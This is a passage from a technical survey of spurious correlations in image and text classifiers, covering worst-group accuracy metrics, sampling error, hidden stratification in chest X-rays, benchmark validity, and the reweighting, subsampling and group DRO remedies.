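Delzer and Bender suggest another reason for the poor results on Squares: simple features such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers, which a method that retrains only the last layer cannot change. Their CFKD results are evidence against this. CFKD also retrained only the last layer, starting from the same networks, and raised worst-group accuracy on symmetric Squares from 1.8% to 88.3%. The frozen features must therefore have contained enough information about the small square, and DFR failed there because it lacked suitable examples.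 CFKD had far more of them. Unlike the other methods, it also had help from a teacher network, which was trained on a balanced version of the same dataset and stood in for a human expert.

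## How minority-group accuracy is measured

The same network can have an average accuracy of 97% or 86% on Waterbirds, depending on how the average is calculated. Worst-group accuracy has a single definition, but it is often calculated from fewer than 200 test examples, and it depends on which groups someone chose to label.

### One network, four scores

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, list the test accuracy of an ERM network on each Waterbirds group.

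| Group | Accuracy | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.3% | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 73.3% | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.3% | 22.0% | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.6% | 1.2% | 11.1% |

One can summarise these figures in four ways:

- The worst-group accuracy is 72.6%.
- The mean over groups, which counts every group equally, is 85.4%.
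- The plain test average, which counts every test image equally, is 85.9%.
- The reweighted average, which weights each group by its share of the training set, is 97.3%.

Sagawa and colleagues report the reweighted average, which estimates the network's accuracy on new data with the same mix of groups as the training set. Liu and colleagues publish an average of 97.3% for this network, so they used the reweighted average too. Other papers seem to use the plain average. For example, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports an average of only 90.7% for ERM, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%.

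Arithmetic can sometimes show whether a reported average is plain or reweighted. Every group makes up at least 11.1% of the test set, so a network with a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% cannot have a plain average above 97.2%. The 98.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for such a network must therefore be a reweighted average.

The choice between the two averages matters most when judging whether a remedy lowers overall accuracy. Suppose a remedy raised both minority groups in the table to 90% and lowered both majority groups by four points. The plain average would rise from 85.9% to 92.3%, while the reweighted average would fall from 97.3% to 94.4%.

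The worst-group accuracy would still be 72.6% if the network made no mistakes in the other three groups. The figure also does not identify which group is worst, and that group can differ between two methods in the same table. Reporting the accuracy of every group avoids both problems and takes little space with four groups.

### Precision and AUC

Group accuracy can also be high when most of a model's positive predictions are wrong. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men and 8,276 men who are not blond. A network with 90% accuracy in both groups labels 164 of the blond men correctly, but it also labels 828 of the other men blond. Its precision among men, the share of its "blond" predictions that are correct, is only about 17%. If it were also 90% accurate in the two groups of women, its precision over the whole set would be 62%.

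A remedy can therefore raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA partly by making the network predict "blond" more often. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. It also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy.

In medical tasks, the condition is often so rare that accuracy is not very informative. In one validation split of ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays, 504 of 11,218 images show a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A model that always answered "no" would be right 95.5% of the time. Researchers usually report AUC instead. They compute it for each group of patients with the condition against the patients without it, and take the lowest AUC as the worst-group score. *Discovering Latent Groups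 for Robust Classification* (2026) uses AUC for skin-lesion images and worst-group accuracy for its other four datasets.

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, but a hospital has to choose a threshold. If a network lowered the score of every X-ray from one hospital by the same amount, the AUC within each hospital would not change, but a common threshold would miss more patients at that hospital.

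### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so a group's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the group has $n$ test examples, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model's true accuracy on a group is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 8.9 percentage points with 20 examples and 3.5 points with 133, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

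CelebA has a much larger test set than Waterbirds, but only 180 of its images show blond men, so a two-point gap between methods on that group amounts to fewer than four photographs. In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO reached 88.9% on CelebA's worst group, with a standard error of 2.3 points, and reweighting reached 83.3%, with a standard error of 2.8. If the two networks' errors were independent, the 5.6-point gap would have a standard error of 3.6 points, so it could be due to chance. The true standard error is probably smaller, because both networks were tested on the same photographs and are likely to misclassify many of the same ones. A paired test would account for this by using only the photographs on which the networks disagree.

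Randomness in training is a second source of noise. Idrissi and colleagues repeated each run five times with different random choices. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 3.7 points for ERM and 7.7 points for Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from Liu and colleagues that retrains a network with extra weight on its early mistakes. Among the methods that used group labels in training, the differences were statistically significant on only one of the four datasets, MultiNLI, where group DRO was best. Averaging over runs reduces the noise from training but not the sampling error from the test set, which all the runs share.

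Validation sets are usually smaller still. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, its worst-group test accuracy was 86.9%, about the same as with the full set. With a twentieth, which would contain about seven waterbirds on land, accuracy fell to 76.0%.

### Why the lowest score is too low

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because chance errors do not cancel out. Suppose four groups all have a true accuracy of 80%. Some will score above 80% by luck and others below, but only the lowest score counts, so the measured worst-group accuracy is below 80% on average. The next table shows its expected value when every group has a true accuracy of 80%.

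| Number of groups | 20 examples per group | 133 examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 71% | 76% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% |
| 100 | 56% | 71% |

The bias in measured worst-group accuracy is largest when the groups are about equally accurate. If one group is far worse than the rest, it almost always has the lowest score, and the measured figure is right on average. The bias therefore puts methods that even out accuracy across groups at a disadvantage. Suppose one network has 80% accuracy in all four groups, and another has 78% in one group and 95% in the others. The first has the higher true worst-group accuracy, but with 133 examples per group, its expected measured score is 76%, against 78% for the second.

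If all four groups have 80% accuracy, the bias on the Waterbirds test set is a little over one point. Gaps of one or two points between methods are therefore weak evidence on Waterbirds, and weaker on CelebA. The Waterbirds scores in the previous section, 92.9% for DFR and 91.4% for group DRO, are best read as a tie. Choosing the best of many runs on a small validation set adds an error in the opposite direction.

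### Who decides what the groups are

Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments depends on how the groups are defined. The usual score is the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups. Comments that mention none of the eight identities used to define these groups, about 60% of the total, don't count toward the score. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups directly, so Liu and colleagues trained it on the four groups of the simplified version and scored it on the 16.

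Labeling more attributes offers some protection against choosing the wrong one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with group DRO on CelebA, replacing the label for sex with one for lipstick. They also added four attributes that have little to do with hair colour, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. The network's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it trained on the original groups and 37.8% for ERM. But this worked because lipstick is closely related to sex. Attributes unrelated to the shortcut would probably have helped much less.

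Groups can also differ in ways unrelated to the attribute that defines them. If two demographic groups have different diseases, a gap in accuracy between them may only show that some diseases are harder to detect. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by sampling the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group.

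### Pneumothorax and the chest drain

None of these scores can reveal a failure in a group that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found such a group in ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). They studied an existing network that detects 14 conditions. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to published results.

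A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain. A drain is a tube that lets out the air around a collapsed lung, so a patient with one is already receiving treatment. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
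|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

In 80% of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases, the patient already had a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition. The overall score therefore mostly reflected how well the network did on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. It was much worse at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal and are the ones a hospital would want it to find.

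The published figures do not quite fit together. If both AUCs were calculated using the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be their average weighted by the number of cases, $0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.77 = 0.91$, instead of 0.87. The average would be 0.87 if about 60% of the cases had drains, as 300 of the 504 cases in the validation split mentioned earlier do. Either way, the AUC is much higher for cases with drains than for cases without them.

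The gap alone does not prove that the network used the drain, since treated cases might be easier to see for other reasons. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, and drains are not equally common in the two sexes. On another X-ray dataset, CheXpert, the difference in AUC between the sexes was highly significant with the natural mix of drains, but was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data by drain. The test could have missed a small difference, but drains appear to explain much of the gap between the sexes.

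Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden groups:

- **Schema completion.** An expert lists the important subtypes in advance and labels them in the test set. For a hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994, this showed that it detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The method finds only what the expert thought to list.
- **Error auditing.** An expert looks for patterns in the mistakes, as with the drains. Rare groups are easy to miss.
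- **Clustering.** An algorithm divides the test examples by their features in the network, and an expert inspects the clusters with the most errors. Among pneumothorax cases, 17% of a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of a low-error one. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method barely separated the known subtypes.

Clustering also has a more basic limit. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to discard variation irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a scanner records an image. Examples that differ in this way may then lie close together in the network's features, even if the difference causes errors.

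Labels can be less reliable in some groups. In the bone X-rays, only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were labeled "abnormal." The network's AUC for this disease was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. The score may be low partly because the test set counts some correct answers as mistakes.

### What the standard benchmarks test

Three of the four standard datasets combine a shortcut with a rare class. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images in the Waterbirds dataset, blond people 14.9% in CelebA, and toxic comments 11.3% in CivilComments. A model can do badly on blond men because it uses gender as a shortcut or because few people in the dataset are blond.

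The group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for ERM help separate the effects of class imbalance from those of the spurious correlation. On CelebA, the network correctly classified 47.2% of blond men, 89.1% of blond women, and over 95% of the people in each of the two non-blond groups. The lower accuracy on both blond groups suggests that class imbalance contributed to the errors, but the large gap between blond men and blond women suggests that the correlation with sex did too. On Waterbirds, the two minority groups had almost the same accuracy even though landbirds are the more common class, so the background seems to be the main problem there.

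Yang and colleagues separate four kinds of difference between training and test data: spurious correlation, rare attribute values, rare classes, and attribute values missing from training. By their classification, Waterbirds has the first three, and CelebA has spurious correlation and rare classes. They do not count MultiNLI or CivilComments as cases of spurious correlation. MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with just 874 test images, is the only one of their 12 datasets with spurious correlation alone. Existing methods helped with some of the four kinds and not with others, so a method's average score across datasets is weak evidence of how well it handles shortcuts.

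The benchmarks may also be too easy. Idrissi and colleagues discarded training examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest. This left 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO on the full set. On CelebA, training on 3.4% of the images gave 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for group DRO. They conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the methods that use all the data use it poorly. On MultiNLI, by contrast, discarding data gave a worst-group accuracy nine points lower than group DRO.

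### Disagreement over the best method

A good benchmark should help people choose a method for their own data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, checked whether published worst-group accuracies rank methods consistently across benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with results on CelebA, and negatively with results on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

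Some of this disagreement is to be expected. Yang and colleagues do not list spurious correlation among the problems of NICO++, which has 60 classes, six contexts and some combinations with no training examples. Its worst-group scores also look very coarse. Bell and colleagues report three scores of 37.78%, 35.56% and 33.33%, which match 17, 16 and 15 correct answers out of 45. The best method on NICO++ may therefore beat group DRO by only two correct answers.

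Bell and colleagues propose three tests of a benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others of similar difficulty. They measure the difficulty that the shortcut causes by

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})},$$

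where $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with equal total weight on every group. $K$ is high when reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable. As a check, the researchers strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and $K$ rose.

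| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM over groups | Spread over methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher is better. ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition on altered backgrounds, fails all three tests, and MultiNLI fails the third. The MultiNLI result is less certain because its $K$ comes from a language model, while most of the others come from an image network, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing $K$ across the two.

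For a new dataset, they recommend computing $K$ and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. This approach gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets they tried. But compared with using group DRO everywhere, it improved worst-group accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points, and on MetaShift it was 3.6 points worse. Computing $K$ also requires group labels, so the approach cannot help with hidden groups.

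Bell and colleagues also argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary labels for sex could harm people who do not fit them. Researchers still use it. Jo and colleagues and *SAGE* (2026) both include CelebA alongside Waterbirds.

### Newer benchmarks

Some recent work makes the old tasks harder. Waterbirds-100% removes the minority groups from the training set, so a method cannot find a few counterexamples and give them more weight. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement*, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% on ordinary Waterbirds to 46.4% on Waterbirds-100%, and its variation between runs rose from 1.5 to 6.9 points. UrbanCars, which *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses as a harder companion to CelebA, has two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background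 and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, correlate with the label.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) addresses the small number of groups by redrawing 12 image collections, each with 20 classes, in 20 visual styles. This gives 400 groups per collection and 4,800 in total. Researchers can choose how many classes and styles to use and how strongly the two correlate. In the main experiments, each class had one dominant style, and the other class-style combinations kept only 5% to 20% of their training images. The validation and test sets were balanced.

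The ranking of methods changed with more groups. Discarding data to balance the groups remained competitive and often beat group DRO. With 12 classes and 12 styles, no method that trained without group labels was significantly better than ERM on any of the eight collections tested. Mussard and colleagues suggest that a greater variety of styles makes a network less dependent on any one of them.

The bias of the minimum is another possible explanation. The smallest texture collection has at most 36 test images per group. If all 144 groups had a true accuracy of 60%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 38% on average. That much noise makes real differences between methods hard to detect. On the harder collections, worst-group accuracy did approach zero while average accuracy stayed fairly high. The researchers recognise the problem and propose choosing models by the mean accuracy of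 the few worst groups, but they still use the single worst group for the final score.

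## Training with known groups: reweighting, subsampling and group DRO

If every training example has a group label, the most direct remedy is to change how much each group counts in training. Reweighting gives more weight to examples from small groups, while subsampling discards examples from large ones. Group DRO adjusts the weights throughout training, giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Whichever method is used, the finished classifier needs no group labels, because its only input is the image or text.

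### Fixed weights and smaller datasets

Reweighting divides the loss of each example by its group's share of the training set, $\hat{p}_g = n_g/n$:

$$L_{\text{rw}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_g L_g(f).$$

Every group then counts equally, whatever its size. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land has as much weight as 62.5 landbirds on land. Another option is to leave the losses unweighted and sample the training examples so that each group is equally likely to be drawn. The expected gradient is the same up to a constant factor, but examples from rare groups repeat often. In one epoch on CelebA, such a sampler draws each image of a blond man about 29 times.

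Subsampling keeps every example in the smallest group and randomly draws the same number from each of the other groups. This is done once, before training, and the model is then trained on the resulting dataset with ordinary ERM. Subsampling leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 images in CelebA and 9,126 of the 206,175 sentence pairs in MultiNLI. In the subsampled data, the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label.

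### One update of group DRO

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. An earlier algorithm did this by picking the group with the highest average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their 2019 version spreads the weight over all the groups, using the identity

$$\max_g L_g(f) = \max_{q}\, \sum_g q_g\, L_g(f),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest term. Training then alternates between the weights and the network. With mini-batches, one update goes as follows.

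1. Measure the average loss $L_g$ of each group in the batch.
2. Multiply each weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the network with the loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

The next table gives an example of this for Waterbirds, with made-up losses and $\eta = 0.1$. The last column shows the weights after ten updates if the losses stayed the same.

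| Group | Loss | Weight at start | After one update | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.05 | 25.0% | 23.9% | 14.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.60 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 24.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.15 | 25.0% | 24.1% | 15.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.20 | 25.0% | 26.8% | 45.1% |

Waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the weight throughout training in ERM, but in group DRO they soon have nearly half. As their loss falls, the weight moves to whichever group then has the highest loss.

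The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to each epoch's running time. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error of the averaged solution shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates if the loss is convex in the model's parameters. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so they rely on experiments for a ResNet.

Whether fixed weights can give the same solution as group DRO also depends on convexity. In the convex case, some set of weights always exists for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss, though finding those weights means solving the group DRO problem first. Without convexity, there may be none. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two training examples and a single parameter. The group DRO solution has a loss of 0.6 on the worse-fitted example. Under any fixed weighting, the weighted loss is lowest at a value that fits one example well and has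 a loss of 1.0 on the other.

### The 2019 regularisation experiment

None of this helps much once a network fits every training example. The group losses are then all close to zero, so $e^{\eta L_g}$ is close to 1 for every group and the weights hardly move. The gradients are also close to zero, even when multiplied by 62.5.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training with ERM and group DRO in three ways: with standard settings until the networks fitted the data, with much stronger weight decay, and with early stopping.

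| Regularisation | Dataset | Average test, ERM / DRO | Worst-group training, ERM / DRO | Worst-group test, ERM / DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% / 97.4% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 60.0% / 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% / 94.7% | 99.9% / 100.0% | 41.1% / 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5% / 82.0% | 99.9% / 99.0% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 95.7% / 96.6% | 35.7% / 97.5% | 21.3% / 84.6% |
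| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 95.8% / 93.5% | 40.4% / 93.4% | 37.8% / 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% / 93.2% | 7.1% / 74.2% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% / 91.8% | 14.2% / 85.1% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% / 81.4% | 78.6% / 83.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO was no better than ERM on CelebA, less than a point better on MultiNLI, and 17 points better on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, but the Waterbirds gap is far too large for sampling error in the test set to explain. The group losses differ early in training, so the two methods can produce different networks even if both eventually fit every training example.

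The results were very different with strong weight decay. The researchers raised the coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The networks could no longer fit all the training data, so the training objective determined which examples they got wrong. ERM's accuracy on the worst group in training fell to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. If the worst groups were the smallest ones, ERM misclassified about 36 waterbirds on land and 830 blond men, less than 1% of each training set. Errors on so few examples add little to the average loss that ERM minimizes, and its average test accuracy on CelebA rose by a point. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, so the same errors would raise its objective substantially.

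Regularisation alone therefore made the problem worse. With group DRO, however, it kept training and test accuracy close together, so that a good worst-group score in training carried over to new images. Early stopping, which cut the image networks' training from 50 or 300 epochs to one, worked in much the same way. On MultiNLI, stronger weight decay did not help, and only early stopping gave group DRO a lead.

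The strongly regularised runs differ from the standard ones in learning rate as well as weight decay, because the researchers had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable. But ERM and group DRO used the same settings within each row, so the gaps between them come from the objective.

### An allowance for small groups

Even with strong weight decay, small groups lose more accuracy between training and test than large ones. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy dropped by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore still mean unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that depends on group size:

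$$\min_f \max_g \left\{ L_g(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The constant $C$ is a hyperparameter. With $C = 2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the waterbirds' training loss must be 0.23 lower than the landbirds' for the two groups to count as equally bad. The same term would have no effect in ERM, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

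The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where the drop in accuracy from training to test varied less between groups. On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ made validation accuracy about equal across groups, while $C = 4$ overcorrected, improving accuracy on the small groups at the expense of the large ones. The form $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ comes from general bounds on how far training and test loss can differ, and Sagawa and colleagues call it a heuristic.

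### Why weights wear off and deletion does not

A linear model trained for a long time approaches the max-margin solution, which must give every training example a margin of at least 1. Example weights do not appear in the definition of this solution, so an example with a weight of 62.5 imposes the same constraint as one with a weight of 1.

To see how the weights lose their effect during training, take the loss at a large margin, which is about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $\omega$ gives

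$$\omega e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln \omega)}.$$

The weighted example behaves like an unweighted one whose margin is smaller by $\ln\omega$, which is 4.1 for a weight of 62.5, so gradient descent pushes its margin about 4.1 higher than it otherwise would. Margins grow without limit during training, and this difference matters a lot when typical margins are around 5 but much less when they are around 100.

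Deleting an example removes its constraint, which can change the solution. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 examples, 50 of them in the minority, the max-margin solution relied mostly on the shortcut and was right on only about a quarter of new minority examples. Reweighting would not change this solution. But if we discard all but 50 of the majority examples, the shortcut is right as often as it is wrong, and its weight drops to about zero. The classifier is then right about 84% of the time in every group, which for the majority is a drop from over 99%.

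Subsampling can help even without a shortcut. Suppose one class has 1,000 examples spread normally around $-3$ and the other has 10 around $+3$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The example closest to the other class typically lies at about 0.2 in the large class and about 1.5 in the small one. The max-margin boundary runs halfway between them, at 0.85, which is close enough to the small class to misclassify 1.6% of it. Subsampling the large class to 10 examples would typically move the boundary to near 0 and reduce the error to about 0.1%. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling beats ERM for classes with tails, such as these, and makes no difference for classes without tails, such as uniform ones.

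Sagawa and colleagues tried subsampling on large networks in their 2020 study of memorisation.

| CelebA | Share of data used | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, reweighting | 100% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, subsampling | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Larger networks did worse than smaller ones on the worst group when trained with reweighting, but with subsampling they did better both on average and on the worst group. The large network also beat the best small one while training on one image in thirty.

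The invariance argument requires a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the results showing no effect of weights all concern such losses. With a loss that falls like $1/m$, where $m$ is the margin, a weight would rescale the margin by a constant factor, however large the margins grew. *Importance Tempering* (2022) still uses large networks but increases the minority's margins instead of its weights, and reports higher worst-group accuracy even when the network fits all its training data.

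The argument also assumes that the model can fit every example, which is often untrue when one refits only the last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse this case for two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss. Let $\pi$ be the share of the rare class and $\delta$ the number of features per training example. The weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

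$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. With $\pi = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$ it is 4, but the best weight is 7. Subsampling would keep two fifths of the data and raise $\delta$ to 0.5. If the class centres are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error of 5.5% in both classes with the best weight and 9.1% with subsampling. Once $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, no weight is large enough to equalise the errors.

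So the better choice depends on the model's capacity. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) also favors reweighting for models too small to fit all the training data, since reweighting uses every example, and subsampling for larger models.

### A comparison with equal tuning

Researchers often tune a new method more than the methods they compare it with. Idrissi and colleagues instead tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method on each dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also tried versions that balance only the classes and so need no group labels in training.

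| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Subsampling classes | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighting classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
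| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and the other two group methods 81.3%. Subsampling classes is worse than ERM overall, perhaps because a random draw from the larger class can leave out most of an already tiny group.

ERM does far better here than in 2019, when it scored 47.8% on CelebA. This is partly because Idrissi and colleagues searched more settings and used group labels to choose among them, even for ERM.

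The methods differ more in how much they depend on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection using only runs with weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling. This pattern is expected from the max-margin argument, although that argument is proved only for linear models.

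Subsampling can also take much less compute. The best subsampling run on CelebA processed about 45,000 images, compared with 2.5 million for the best group DRO run. Subsampling did not reduce compute on Waterbirds, because it needed about 175 passes through its 224 images, while group DRO needed only six through the full set.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that reweighting with early stopping amounts to subsampling, because when training stops the network has seen every minority example but only some of the majority. They report that on CelebA the network has seen 44% of majority images after three epochs, but that figure fits a single epoch. After three epochs the share would be about 83%, and after about six, the length of their best run, the network had seen nearly all of them. Reweighting with early stopping therefore resembles subsampling less than they suggest, at least on CelebA.

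### The MultiNLI exception

On MultiNLI, group DRO beat both reweighting and subsampling by more than eight points. Idrissi and colleagues attribute this to how rare the shortcut is. Few sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the correlation does limited harm. Balancing the groups removes the correlation completely, but subsampling does this by discarding more than 95% of the pairs. Reweighting raises the pairs with a negation word from 7% of the training signal to half of it and repeats each entailment pair with a negation word about 23 times per epoch. Group DRO gives a small group extra weight only while its loss is high.

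Two other results support this explanation. In the 2019 study, reweighting scored 64.8% on MultiNLI's worst group, below ERM's 66.4%, and Sagawa and colleagues found that it favoured the rare group and did worse on the others. More recently, Hill and colleagues refitted last layers on data with different group proportions and found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. They cite work from 2025 which found that the best mix for this dataset has more majority than minority examples. Equal weights are a convention and are not guaranteed to give the best worst-group accuracy.

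### The cost in average accuracy

Giving small groups more weight in training usually makes a model less accurate on the large ones. The figures below come from the 2019 study's final comparison, which searched over weight decay, stopping points and, for group DRO, the constant $C$. Each cell gives average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, followed by worst-group accuracy.

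| Average / worst group | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. On Waterbirds, reweighting had 1.6 points higher average accuracy than group DRO but 3.4 points lower worst-group accuracy, so a user who expects few birds on the wrong background might reasonably prefer reweighting. Much of group DRO's drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds comes from its adjustment for small groups, which lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7% in the experiment with strong weight decay.

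Some trade-off between robustness and accuracy may be unavoidable. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) derives the worst-group error of linear classifiers that fit all their data under an adjusted loss. The size of the adjustment determines the balance between robustness and accuracy. It is an open question whether a different kind of estimator could avoid this trade-off.

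### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that reweighting is fragile. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues balanced the groups in three ways and tracked worst-group accuracy during training. On CelebA and CivilComments, it dropped dramatically both when they weighted the losses and when they sampled rare examples more often. Weighting the losses also caused a collapse on MultiNLI. Subsampling avoided these collapses. Convergence to the max-margin solution can't fully explain them, because in the same study a refitted last layer was still far from that solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

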